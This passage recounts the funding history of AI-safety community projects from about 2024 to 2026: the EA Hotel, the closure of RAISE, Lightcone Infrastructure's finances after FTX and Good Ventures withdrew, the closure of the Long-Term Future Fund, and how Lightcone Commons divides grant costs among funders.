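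The appeal missed its target, but gifts from alumni and other supporters kept the hotel open for several more months while the staff approached new funders. When the hotel had just over a month's money left, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made an emergency grant that lasted to the end of 2024. The EA Infrastructure Fund, one of the EA Funds pools, then paid for another full year, as CEEALAR (2024) announced. Without the small gifts, which could not have sustained it for long, the hotel might have closed before the larger grants arrived.

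### The price of staying open

Colbourn had run the hotel without pay since 2018. In 2025 Attila Ujvari became its first full-time, paid director. That November, in *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*, Ujvari and colleagues wrote that the nineteenth-century roof was at risk of collapse and would cost £30,000 to repair. The hotel again had about four months' funding left. Six years earlier, the organisers had hoped that alumni would take over funding the hotel, but institutions now supplied 84% of the money, and alumni and all other sources supplied the rest.

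They put the budget for 2026 at £270,000, but they also described a gap of £330,000 as about 90% of the budget, which implies a total of about £367,000. Even the lower figure comes to £13,500 a year for each of about 20 residents, compared with the £7,500 the hotel was spending in late 2023. Besides room and board, the new budget covered a three-month AI safety fellowship, two long hackathons and a system for tracking what residents achieve.

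Ujvari's team thought that funders would find a fellowship easier to assess than housing for people who direct their own work. One commenter feared that a fellowship would spoil the hotel, saying that the movement already had plenty of fellowships but lacked a place where people could work "without constantly performing for funders". Another agreed that open-ended stays were the hotel's most distinctive feature but accepted that it might have to offer what funders would support.

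The hotel's Manifund page, from its 2023 appeal, shows $3,226 from 21 donations towards a goal of $150,000. Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen gave $1,050 of that, and the other 20 donations averaged about $109.

Some evidence suggests that the hotel's approach works. Two residents who had come from banking and technology won funding in 2023 to start a British branch of ML4Good, which runs short, intensive AI safety courses. One of the organisers later co-founded ML4Good as a separate organisation, with a grant for 18 courses over 18 months. In 2023 the operations manager estimated that, of about 200 former guests the hotel had some information on, at least half still worked on effective altruist causes. He thought at least a third of those, or about 33 people, could not have done so without the hotel, though he apologised for the lack of solid data.

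According to CEEALAR, residents now pay between nothing and £900 a month, depending on their means, and can stay for up to a year. Visitors who just like the community pay £30 or more a night, which helps subsidise the residents.

### Why the course closed and the hotel didn't

RAISE closed in June 2019, before it could have faced competition from the better-funded courses that followed. AGI Safety Fundamentals, which succeeded where RAISE had failed, began in Cambridge in 2021, and BlueDot Impact, the organisation that took over that course, came later.

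Lack of money did more damage. Alfrink had run out when he quit, and constantly looking for more had kept him from checking the lessons. But the hotel nearly ran out of money at least four times and stayed open. Colbourn owned the building and could cover a bad month himself, whereas Alfrink was a student with almost no savings and no connections to funders. The hotel was also easier to run, because it needed a cook and a manager, while a course needs people who know the subject.

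RAISE was short of such people, which is the explanation that best fits what the funders told Alfrink. They turned the project down after the hotel had solved its worst staffing problem and the team was producing lessons quickly. They liked its aim but not the product. Alfrink wrote that he himself had not had much technical understanding of AI safety. One outside sceptic thought that the team, with no apparent experience of alignment research, had taught what was obvious instead of what was useful. The two explanations overlap, because more money earlier might have paid for better teachers, or at least given Alfrink time to read the scripts.

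An insider also told Alfrink that AI safety needed better research more than it needed more researchers, which would be an argument against almost any introductory course. But Open Philanthropy later became a major funder of BlueDot, which suggests either that opinion changed or that execution had been the bigger problem with RAISE.

In 2021 Alfrink added a note about the Cambridge course to his post-mortem. He was surprised to find that the course's main advantage was its use of existing readings, rather than money or senior staff. The organisers assigned these readings and concentrated on teaching them, which he thought made the work "orders of magnitude easier". He was perplexed that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of it.

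Alfrink was probably too hard on himself. When RAISE started in 2017, much of the material was scattered through difficult papers, and the Alignment Forum's three introductory series did not begin until October 2018. Someone planning a course in 2021 had far more to choose from. But he could have changed his approach in RAISE's last eight months, when the new series were appearing and at least one of his neighbours at the hotel was reading them alongside RAISE's lessons.

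The larger courses have since made volunteers' work easier. A group in Toronto used the AI governance readings from AGI Safety Fundamentals, so its host didn't have to write a syllabus. People read each piece at the meeting and then discussed it. BlueDot also sponsors a reading group on testing AI models, which volunteers run independently. Its schedule for 27 October 2026 listed Jonathan Bostock presenting a paper he had co-written, much as Elverlin's guests had been doing for years.

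## Lightcone Infrastructure: large funders arrive and leave, 2021–2026

In the first half of 2021, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy gave the LessWrong team about $1.5 million, more than it is known to have raised in its first four years. That October the team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure. *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (Habryka, 2021) explained that the old name no longer fitted because the team now also made grants, ran events, supported other forums and offered office space in the San Francisco Bay Area.

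The team had moved in this direction because of interviews with LessWrong's users. Many said their biggest problems were finding people to work with and getting good, detailed feedback, and Habryka didn't think new website features could help much with either. A year of lockdowns had also left people keen to meet in person.

### From an office to a hotel

Lightcone opened shared offices in downtown Berkeley in 2021 for people and organisations working on AI safety and other risks to humanity's future. They applied for places, and Lightcone's staff handled practical matters. That December, Lightcone brought about 60 students to Berkeley for two weeks to learn about alignment and meet people in the field.

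Lightcone found mixing the two groups harder than it had hoped. Habryka told donors on Manifund that established researchers felt overwhelmed when a programme for newcomers was running, and that some newcomers put them on a pedestal. He came to think that separate buildings around a shared courtyard would work better than one large office, because people could meet outside and still work undisturbed.

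After a year or two of running the offices, Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel in Berkeley, for $16.5 million. It spent about $6 million renovating the hotel and named it Lighthaven. The whole project cost about 250 times the $90,000 Habryka had when he started rebuilding LessWrong. Mostly the same team of web developers managed the construction. They filled the campus with nooks that seat at most about eight people, because at ordinary conferences people talk standing up in hallways, where a good conversation soon has 20 listeners.

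Habryka expected Lighthaven to lose about $1 million a year and planned for donors to cover the loss. The interest on the mortgage alone was $1 million a year. FTX never gave money for the hotel, but it encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively.

### Three large funders

In 2022 Lightcone got very roughly a third of its money from each of SFF, the FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy. FTX gave around $4 million, according to Habryka, mostly for the offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

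Open Philanthropy supported Lightcone in September 2022, though its account of later grants does not state the amount. In 2023 it recommended another $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work.

Open Philanthropy had thus begun to withdraw about a year before Good Ventures ruled out further support. Habryka had asked it for money to develop Lightspeed Grants, which would let more donors use the S-Process, the software Lightcone had built with SFF. He says that after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy's staff unexpectedly told him they would fund only LessWrong, and that they never asked what the rest would cost.

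He saw this as a failure to help AI safety find more funders. The complaint surprised one reader, since Tallinn was already paying for such work and was the natural person to ask. Habryka answered that Lightspeed was meant to attract other donors, and that he had wanted money only to build and run it, not to give away. He conceded that leaving this to Tallinn was not a crazy decision.

### FTX asks for its money back

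When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its new managers had to recover what they could for the people it owed. American bankruptcy law lets them reclaim some of the payments a company made in the two years before it failed, and they don't always have to show that anyone meant to cheat. A recipient may have to return money if the company was insolvent when it paid and got nothing of similar value back, as with a charitable grant.

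AI Safety Camp had set money aside for this, but Lightcone had already spent almost all its FTX money. Habryka says he offered FTX a large part of Lightcone's assets and cash, worth more than what was unspent and uncommitted when FTX collapsed. He says FTX refused without making a counter-offer. FTX reportedly complained that Lightcone and CFAR had ignored several attempts to contact them in 2023. Both accounts may be true if Habryka made the offer at a different time.

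FTX and its sister company Alameda Research sued in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 May 2024 over grants meant for Lightcone. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists CFAR, Lightcone and a company called Lightcone Rose Garden among the defendants. CFAR was sued because it had received the grants as Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, an arrangement that had spared Habryka a lot of paperwork in 2017.

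Lightcone settled for $1.7 million. Habryka describes this as about half of what FTX had given, though it is closer to 43% of the $4 million. Legal fees took another 15% or so, so Lightcone kept around 40% of the grants at most, after doing nearly all the work they were meant to fund. Habryka also spent most of his energy for a year on the case.

Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million. They treated most of it as an advance on future donations, which later made SFF's support less valuable.

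### Why Good Ventures left

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. It said that it had expanded quickly and that each new area took up its leaders' time and energy. It wanted to concentrate on fewer areas, ones its leaders felt more committed to. Good Ventures made the decision itself rather than leaving it to Open Philanthropy's staff, and said it did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

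The statement did not name the sub-causes. According to Habryka, one was "rationality community building", and the rule excluded such work even if it mostly helped AI safety researchers who were not rationalists.

Dustin Moskovitz explained his reasons in the EA Forum discussion of the announcement. He thought readers were too quick to reduce them to bad publicity. He wrote that energy, attention, political influence and his tolerance for stress were all scarcer than money, and that every area he funded used up some of each. He also felt responsible for what his grants led to, and was tired of finding that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed.

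He also objected to what rationalists call decoupling, or judging what people say on one subject separately from their opinions on others. He thought it had become a kind of purity test, and that the community welcomed people with very fringe opinions as long as they had at least one unpopular view that was true. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if supporting it did more good than harm on average.

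Habryka replied that rationalists are very selective about whom they respect, and that they can consider someone's argument despite his other opinions without welcoming him into the community. He called the new policy a blacklist. Good Ventures still funded AI safety, and Lightcone wanted Open Philanthropy to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, not by whom it associated with. He feared that researchers would learn to avoid any conclusion that might embarrass a funder.

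He also doubted that Moskovitz had to defend every grant. Billionaires don't explain why they buy yachts, he argued, so they shouldn't have to explain their donations. Moskovitz answered with the example of a 2019 grant he had made to a group that, years later, supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. People in the city blamed Moskovitz, even though he had not voted for the man and the grant was for unrelated work. For the same reason, he did not think he could avoid responsibility by giving a lump sum to an independent grantmaker.

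Moskovitz and Habryka both wanted AI safety to have more large donors. Moskovitz also conceded that his broad approach would miss some good projects. He had first tried to identify individual grants that would cause trouble, but could not tell at the time which ones would. Habryka thought the combined work of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was quite bad for the world, which probably made him harder to defend as a grantee.

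In a later podcast episode, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka said that Moskovitz's growing concern for his reputation had tightly constrained Open Philanthropy from about mid-2023 or early 2024. He said projects had to be obviously safe, not merely safe, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was "pretty one sided". Moskovitz's comments confirm that reputation mattered to him, but he also plainly disliked some of the work he had been funding.

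Lightcone tells donors that its old funders still think highly of it and left for other reasons. Good Ventures' statement supports this, but Open Philanthropy's position is less clear. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of its grants to Lightcone, wrote that Good Ventures left before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue, and that he didn't know what it would have decided. He thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had done a great deal of good. But users write most of what appears there, so he suspected that each extra dollar for the staff achieved much less than the one before. He guessed, using a figure he called "very made-up", that this drop was 3 to 10 times steeper than for many other grantees.

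Good Ventures later agreed to consider some of the work it had dropped, including research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. At the end of 2025, Habryka still believed Lightcone was on a blacklist.

### Half of SFF's money

SFF remained a funder, but two things limit its support for Lightcone. The first is its strict conflict-of-interest rule, which bars evaluators from recommending money for their friends' projects. Habryka's team knows so many people in the field that about half of SFF's evaluators have typically had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone, and this has reduced Lightcone's funding. Similar connections had earlier put Habryka himself on SFF's panels.

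The second limit comes from the FTX settlement. Tallinn expects to pay only half of each grant that SFF's evaluators recommend for Lightcone until the unpaid halves add up to $1.29 million. The evaluators would have to recommend $2.58 million in total before Lightcone received full grants again.

Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone was left with a sixth of its former funding, because two of its three equally large funders had gone and the third would give half as much as before. Lightcone had also never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, because Habryka helped to manage that fund.

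### Two donors and $2 million

During 2023 Lightcone closed the rented offices and cut its spending from about $8 million a year to about $3 million. It also asked LessWrong's readers for money on 14 June (LessWrong, *Lightcone Infrastructure*, 2021).

Four donors from that year are known by name. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $1 million, and so did Jed McCaleb, who had already given to LessWrong through SFF's process. Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Patrick LaVictoire, who in 2015 had welcomed new users to MIRI's research forum, gave $50,000. Buterin and McCaleb supplied 93% of the $2.15 million that the four gave. Both had made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, as had a funder Lightcone had lost earlier.

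Habryka thanked many others for substantial gifts, without giving amounts. But losing the foundations had not yet made Lightcone a project of small donors.

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| To July 2022 | SFF, including grants to LessWrong before 2021 | more than $2.3 million |
| 2022 | FTX | about $4 million |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | not stated |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy, for LessWrong and new projects | $2,590,000 |
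| 2023 | Open Philanthropy, exit grant | $370,000 |
| 2023 | Vitalik Buterin | $1,000,000 |
| 2023 | Jed McCaleb | $1,000,000 |
| 2023 | Scott Alexander | $100,000 |
| 2023 | Patrick LaVictoire | $50,000 |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation, for the FTX settlement | $1,700,000 |

Habryka also moved the team out of CFAR and into its own new charity. On Manifund he asked for $1 million towards its $2.7 million budget. About half of that budget was for LessWrong and a third for Lighthaven. The page shows $82,005 raised, which is less than Scott Alexander gave in a single gift.

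### The appeal of 2024

In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million. It expected to spend $4.45 million over the next year and earn $2.55 million, nearly all from Lighthaven, which left a gap of $1.9 million. It owed another $1 million for a year's mortgage interest, which it had postponed from November to March.

A LessWrong user called Drethelin opened the appeal with $150,000, and Lightcone named part of Lighthaven's gardens after him. Many smaller donors wrote that they were paying for something they had used for years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000, having tried to choose an amount that would keep LessWrong going if all its users followed the same rule. He regarded this mostly as cooperation, and thought that once Lightcone had avoided deep cuts, further money would probably do more good elsewhere. Another donor gave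 $10,000 because he had learned to think about AI on LessWrong, where he could get comments on a draft in days, while replies from strangers in academic philosophy had taken years.

Anyone can read LessWrong for free, so each reader has a reason to let others pay for it. Greenblatt's rule is a sensible answer to this old problem, but Lightcone would have needed 1,000 people to follow it, at $3,000 each.

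The appeal raised just over $2 million, about $1 million short of the target. To cover the gap, Lightcone prepared to mortgage a property worth about $1 million that it owned next to Lighthaven. Banks dislike lending to charities and offered poor terms. In mid-2025, SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave enough to cover the late interest, so Lightcone did not need the loan.

### The accounts for 2025

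| What donations paid for in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's loss | $0.4 million |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| Lighthaven's interest for 2024 | $1.0 million |
| **Total** | **$3.1 million** |

Lightcone received almost exactly this much in donations. LessWrong and the smaller projects accounted for most of the ordinary costs, but including the late interest, 45% of the money went to the hotel.

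Habryka had expected Lighthaven to break even in 2025, with costs and revenue of about $2.6 million each. Revenue was $3.2 million and costs were $3.6 million, including about $300,000 of property tax that Lightcone hopes to recover by applying for a charity's exemption. If the application succeeds, the venue will have nearly covered its costs.

Lightcone argues that the loss is worth paying because Lighthaven gives its clients more than it charges them. It asked many organisations the most they would pay to hold an event there, worked out how much the event would add to its costs, and set the price halfway between. On average, organisers valued an event at twice the extra cost. At that ratio, an event that added $10,000 to Lighthaven's costs would be worth $20,000 to its organiser, a third more than the $15,000 price.

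At that ratio, $3.1 million of event revenue would represent about $4.1 million of value, more than the $3.6 million the venue cost. Clients had a reason to understate what they would pay, because a lower figure reduced their own price. But Lightcone took an average from clients it already knew and applied it to every event. The value is also only what the organisers would have paid, so the argument works for a donor who would have been happy to give those organisers the money.

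Lighthaven also depended heavily on one client, MATS, the research programme that critics of AI Safety Camp preferred. MATS booked the venue for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of Lighthaven's revenue. MATS was about to move to its own building. It paid less per day than most clients, so Habryka thought Lighthaven would eventually earn more without it, but not within a year.

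### Salaries and spending

A commenter on the 2024 appeal asked whether Lightcone had considered halving its salaries. Lightcone had budgeted $1.4 million for a core staff of six, or about $233,000 each including payroll costs. The commenter thought this pay was reasonable for a healthy organisation but not for one that might close, and would have asked for a pay cut in their position. Halving the salary budget would have saved $700,000, nearly a quarter of what Lightcone needed.

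Lightcone's policy is to pay staff about 70% of what Habryka is confident they could earn in industry. By late 2025 it had not raised salaries for quite a while, and he thought they had fallen below that level. Whether the salaries are too high depends on how many staff would stay for less. The founders worked for very little in 2017, but they were younger then and had promised to keep the site going for only five years.

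The same commenter thought Lighthaven was too generous to its clients. They would lose the venue if Lightcone went bankrupt, the commenter argued, so Lightcone could reasonably charge them nearly the most they would pay.

Other critics wanted to support only part of the organisation. One saw LessWrong as a clear success but thought more features might make it worse by cluttering the page. Another thought Lighthaven was valuable and wanted it to become a separate charity, because he was not sure LessWrong did more good than independent blogs. He believed weighted voting encouraged groupthink and LessWrong's growth did little good if it only drew writers away from their own sites.

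Lightcone has been reluctant to divide donations this way. Its staff are generalists who move between projects, and the 2024 budget allotted about 65% of their time to LessWrong. Lightcone says it takes donors' preferences into account, but a donor who likes only the forum still has to trust Habryka's judgement about everything else.

### Mikhail Samin's case against donating

Mikhail Samin (2025), a past donor, criticised Lightcone in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, a post mainly about trust. He published it on 2 November 2025, just as he began Inkhaven, a month-long writing programme at Lighthaven, and later revised it under the title *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*.

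Samin's first complaint was about Lighthaven's dealings with AI companies. The venue had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Habryka had also said he would be willing to rent it to AI companies, perhaps at a higher price, even for recruiting people to make AI more capable. Some of Samin's friends had given money for a place that was supposed to improve humanity's prospects, and they regretted donating when they heard this.

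Habryka confirmed the policy but said everything depended on the price. He might charge three or four times the normal rate, or more, which could cover a large part of Lightcone's costs for months. He argued that at a high enough price, the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained from the event. A commenter pointed out that a company would only agree if it believed the opposite. This objection is hard to answer, since AI companies are at least as good as Lightcone at judging what a recruiting event is worth to them. Habryka could still argue that the money would do more good at Lightcone than the event did harm, but that is a different defence, and some donors would reject it.

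Samin's second complaint was personal. He had told Habryka about another group's plans, hoping the two would work together, and afterwards asked him to use the information only for that purpose. A week later Habryka answered, "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works." Samin concluded that people could not safely share plans with Habryka, even on a common project.

Habryka said Samin was asking for much more than secrecy. Habryka would have had to promise never to let the information influence him in a way that hurt the other group, and he had no idea how to keep such a promise. He said he usually honours late requests for confidentiality and had treated this information as sensitive. Samin replied that he had only asked Habryka not to use it to deliberately harm the group. As far as Samin knew, Habryka never had an opportunity to do so.

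Outsiders can't judge the dispute properly, because neither man has said publicly what the information was or who it was about. One reader became slightly more wary of talking in front of Habryka. Ben Pace, who had helped rebuild LessWrong with him, thought Samin had mistaken Habryka for an ally of the other group.

Samin also suspected that running LessWrong should not cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, especially with help from volunteers and programmers in cheaper countries. Habryka put the minimum at $200,000 to $300,000, and argued that anyone able to run the site unpaid would be giving up at least $200,000 in pay. He thus answers the idea that the site could be nearly free, but doesn't show that it needs several times the minimum. Whether it does depends on how much one values careful moderation and new features.

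A friend of Samin's worried that Habryka could read private messages on LessWrong. Habryka replied that the team looks at them only when a participant reports spam, though he admitted that no special safeguard prevents the team from reading them at other times.

LessWrong users voted the original post down to −60. Habryka called many of its claims false and thought Samin had written it in retaliation; Samin denied both charges. Lightcone later banned Samin from Lighthaven and put him on a list it shares with people who hold events there. On the EA Forum, two commenters said they too would advise against giving to Lightcone, but that Samin's case against doing so was not persuasive.

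### The appeal of December 2025

Habryka published the next appeal on 13 December 2025 and included Samin's summary among the outside opinions of Lightcone. The charity had less than a month's money left. It needed about $2 million to carry on as before and hoped for $3 million. With $1.4 million, it could survive by mortgaging the property next door after all and paying about $70,000 a year in interest. If it raised less than that, Habryka expected to close the charity, sell Lighthaven and find somewhere safe for LessWrong's archive. He did not want to run the site on a much smaller budget in the long run.

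SFF offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million in donations, or at most $325,000. Lightcone had applied for a 25% rate, but the repayment arrangement with Tallinn halved it.

The appeal relied heavily on work that had little to do with the forum. Lightcone had designed the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, and about 5 million people visited the site in 2025. Habryka credited Lightcone with 30% of the scenario's impact, while its authors put the share closer to 15%. They had paid about $100,000, less than the staff time had cost, so Lightcone's donors in effect subsidised the project. Lightcone also made the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It built another in a week for a report on reforming the Democratic Party, whose authors paid the market rate and made clear that they did not endorse Lightcone's other work.

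Much of the team's work on LessWrong that year was moderation. The number of new posts and comments more than tripled, and much of the increase was AI-generated text that broke the site's rules. The team rebuilt its tools and cut the time moderators needed by about 40%. According to Google's figures, the number of users nearly doubled and visits rose by about 65%, though Habryka warned that AI agents had probably inflated the growth by about a factor of two. He had estimated that advertising would bring in only about $40,000 a year, too little to replace donations.

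Donors could also get a T-shirt for giving $1,000, a plaque at Lighthaven for $2,000, or a meeting room or gazebo named after them for $20,000. One small donor had a different reason for giving. He wrote on the fundraising page that he would rather support people who honestly disagreed with him than people who pandered to him.

By June 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, about $57,000 above the level at which Habryka had expected to close. That total may not include gifts that could reach Lightcone by other routes, such as shares and large cryptocurrency transfers. If it also leaves out SFF's match, that would add about $182,000.

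## The Long-Term Future Fund closes and Lightcone Commons opens

Lightcone opened Lightcone Commons, a platform for donors, in the summer of 2026, a few months after raising barely enough to stay open itself. The platform offers wealthy donors and foundations advice on grants, a way to share the cost, and help with the paperwork. One of the first funders to join was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had once paid for several AI Safety Camps. The LTFF was about to close and had roughly $3.7 million left to spend.

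### Why the managers stopped

EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 on average. In August 2026 the fund's managers decided to step back. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, though he warned that the other managers might not share all of them.

The LTFF started when few others made grants for AI safety. By 2026 other grantmakers ran large programmes for technical research, policy, career changes and training newcomers. Parikh also regularly advised new funds, and several funders wanted to know how to spend the billions of dollars that employees of AI companies were likely to give.

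Many people concluded that AI safety needed more grantmakers, but Parikh doubted that a shortage of assessors' hours was the main problem. He thought it mattered more to notice good ideas that others had overlooked and act on them quickly. In his view, full-time grantmakers are poorly placed to do this because they spend little time doing research or building organisations. The LTFF had relied mostly on people who did such work and assessed grants part-time.

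The drawback is that such people always have other work. Habryka was already short of time when he renewed AI Safety Camp's grant in 2019. By 2026 he was starting Lightcone Commons, and Parikh and other managers also felt they had more useful things to do than assess small grants.

Parikh's last reason was the fund's place inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Many of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals or companies, or to work close to politics. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of CEA's time and exposed it to legal trouble or bad publicity. Over time, he found himself choosing grants to suit what CEA could handle. He called this a reasonable trade for CEA, but he didn't want to make it himself.

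In 2017 CEA presented its new funds as a way to make grants that might embarrass a big institution, but by 2026 CEA had become an institution with a reputation to protect.

The managers could have handed the fund to a new team. Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of the particular people donors had trusted with their money, and that a new team should earn its own reputation under another name.

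### The last $3.7 million

The managers set aside about $0.9 million to seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. They kept control of the other $2.8 million or so for existing applicants and other projects concerned with the long-run future, and planned to distribute most of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Lightcone imported nearly all the applications that the LTFF had permission to share, so those applicants did not have to apply again.

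The Transformative AI Fund is part of EA Funds and has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. It accepts applications at any time. Most of its grants will be below $150,000, and it expects to make few above $300,000. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that many institutions don't make grants that small.

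EA Funds credits the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund mainly to a full-time leader who hired a strong team, and it hopes to repeat this with AI. Parikh agrees that small grants need dedicated staff to process applications and paperwork, but doubts that the same staff would develop the deep knowledge needed to back an unfashionable idea.

The new fund may be less useful to camps and courses than the old one. EA Funds thinks AI safety already has "a lot of machinery for finding and developing people" but does much less to help new organisations start. The fund will consider training and other ways to build up the field, but it wants to pay for new people, new organisations or new projects, and the twelfth edition of an existing camp would not count as any of these.

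### How the platform splits a bill

Lightcone Commons uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) method for choosing grants, the S-Process, which funders have used to distribute more than $100 million. Lightcone's earlier programme, Lightspeed Grants, recommended $9.62 million of the $21.29 million in one round that SFF announced.

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a simpler version of the method. Each evaluator lists projects in the order they should receive money. An evaluator might put project A first until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for project B, then fund both until project C looks just as good, and so on. Funders can rank projects the same way. They can also rank evaluators, giving most of their money to the one they trust most and the rest to others.

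When several funders want to pay for the same thing, they divide the cost in proportion to what each is giving away in the round:

funder's payment = size of grant × (funder's total ÷ combined total of all funders who want the grant)

Suppose one funder is giving away $9 million and another $1 million, and both want a project to receive $100,000. The first pays $90,000 and the second $10,000, which is 1% of each one's budget. If the smaller funder wants the project to receive $150,000, the two still split the first $100,000 the same way, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone, for a total of $60,000.

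The same rule applies to evaluators. If two of them recommend a project, they divide its cost according to how much money funders have entrusted to each. An evaluator's budget therefore usually covers more projects than expected, and Habryka advises evaluators to rank many more projects than they could pay for on their own.

The rule is meant to solve an old problem in philanthropy, which is that donors would rather wait. If someone else pays for a project they like, they can spend their own money on something only they care about. Investors, by contrast, want to get into a good company early because they get more of it for their money. Under the S-Process, donors who want the same project fund it together.

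A funder could still cheat by leaving a popular project off the list and letting the others pay for it. The platform makes this harder. Funders can see how the costs would be split before they commit, and they can respond if another funder changes a budget or ranking. The round ends only when every funder has approved the result. Lightcone Commons says on its website that the rule is imperfect but "good enough".

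A donor with $10,000 in a $20 million round would supply 0.05% of the money. If every funder wanted the same project to receive $100,000, this donor would pay $50. The others would together pay $50 less and spend it on their next priorities. If the only other supporter was a funder with $1 million, the small donor would pay about $990. If nobody else wanted the project, the donor could give it the whole $10,000. A small donor's opinion therefore matters most when the large funders have missed something or disagree.

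This donor would probably not get in. Habryka welcomes people who give away at least $100,000 a year and think they are fairly likely to distribute at least $50,000 in the coming round. Someone with $10,000 would have to give to a pooled fund that takes part.

### The first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, and hoped to run another every three months. His tentative list of funders at the launch was:

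| Funder | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Anonymous donor | at least $3 million |
| Another anonymous donor | at least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |
| **Total** | **about $24.3 million** |

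Tallinn and Moskovitz were to provide 62% of this. Tallinn would contribute only if others gave $10 million, and the donors on the list other than him and Moskovitz had promised about $9.3 million. Moskovitz planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund is a separate fund that Parikh also runs.

Moskovitz is a surprising name on the list because he broke with the rationalist community two years earlier. The platform lets him avoid funding projects he doesn't want to support, because it allocates his money using only his own rankings and those of the evaluators he chooses. He can also check his grants before approving them. But he can't stop other funders in the round from supporting projects he dislikes, because no one on the platform has a veto.

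He would also be paying Lightcone. Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. On $5 million, the platform's share would be $150,000, though Lightcone charges large funders less. At the full rate, a $20 million round would bring Lightcone $600,000, and four such rounds a year would bring it $2.4 million. That is more than the $2 million it needed from donors in December 2025 to carry on as before, but some of the money has to pay for screening applications, checking recipients and writing contracts.

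Applicants don't have to be charities. Lightcone can act as fiscal sponsor for individuals whose work counts as charitable, much as CFAR once did for LessWrong, and some funders will also support companies. Applicants describe their work, what they would do with the money, who is involved and a few practical details. Evaluators can also recommend someone who never applied.

A project that can't wait for the next round may get a direct grant from a trusted person, who has a budget from a funder and can spend it without asking anyone else. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also awards it money, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into the person's budget and can be granted again. Habryka planned few direct grants in the first round, but eventually wants most successful applicants to receive some money within a week or two.

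The FTX Future Fund gave people similar budgets in 2022. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, wrote that AI safety might be returning to such "freewheeling regranting" and asked how Lightcone Commons could make it go better this time. Austin Chen of Manifund suggested a kind of court for AI safety that could investigate allegations against people and share its findings with event organisers and others.

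Applications for the first round closed on 23 August. By mid-November the funders had settled their grants, and Lightcone Commons had published a report on the round. Forums and camps were eligible. Habryka had told applicants that both the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund were open to supporting communities of rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers.

Smaller funds have begun to use the platform too. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, people who apply through that fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, also automatically enter the standard round. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in prizes from another small fund and planned to make additional "micro-grants" through Lightcone Commons.

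Outsiders may find it harder to learn why a project got money. The LTFF published many of its managers' reasons, including Habryka's doubts about AI Safety Camp. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lets funders decide whether to publish their grants and evaluators decide whether to publish their rankings. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports and a public database, but the database will omit private grants.

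### A grantee that helps choose grantees

Lightcone had depended on donations for nine years, and it now helps decide where other donations go. Habryka runs the platform and personally selects almost all its evaluators, except those whom funders bring. He was also an evaluator in the first round, and he was a manager of the LTFF when it decided to send its money to the platform.

Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution so that nobody would suspect a conflict of interest. On $2 million, the waiver cost the platform $60,000 and the evaluators $40,000. But the LTFF's contribution made the round larger and presumably counted towards the $10 million that Tallinn required from others, and Lightcone did not waive its fee on Tallinn's money.

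A commenter on the LTFF's announcement welcomed the waiver but pointed out that conflicts of interest mostly arise over who gets the grants. In such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people at Lightcone and the LTFF who choose them. The commenter thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

Lightcone Commons lets evaluators recommend anyone, whereas SFF has a rule against recommending money for friends' projects. Several of the Lightcone Commons evaluators, including Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, work for organisations that depend on donations. Habryka had reason to dislike SFF's rule, which had reduced Lightcone's own funding. The rule protected funders against favouritism, but it also prevented many of the people who knew a project best from recommending it.

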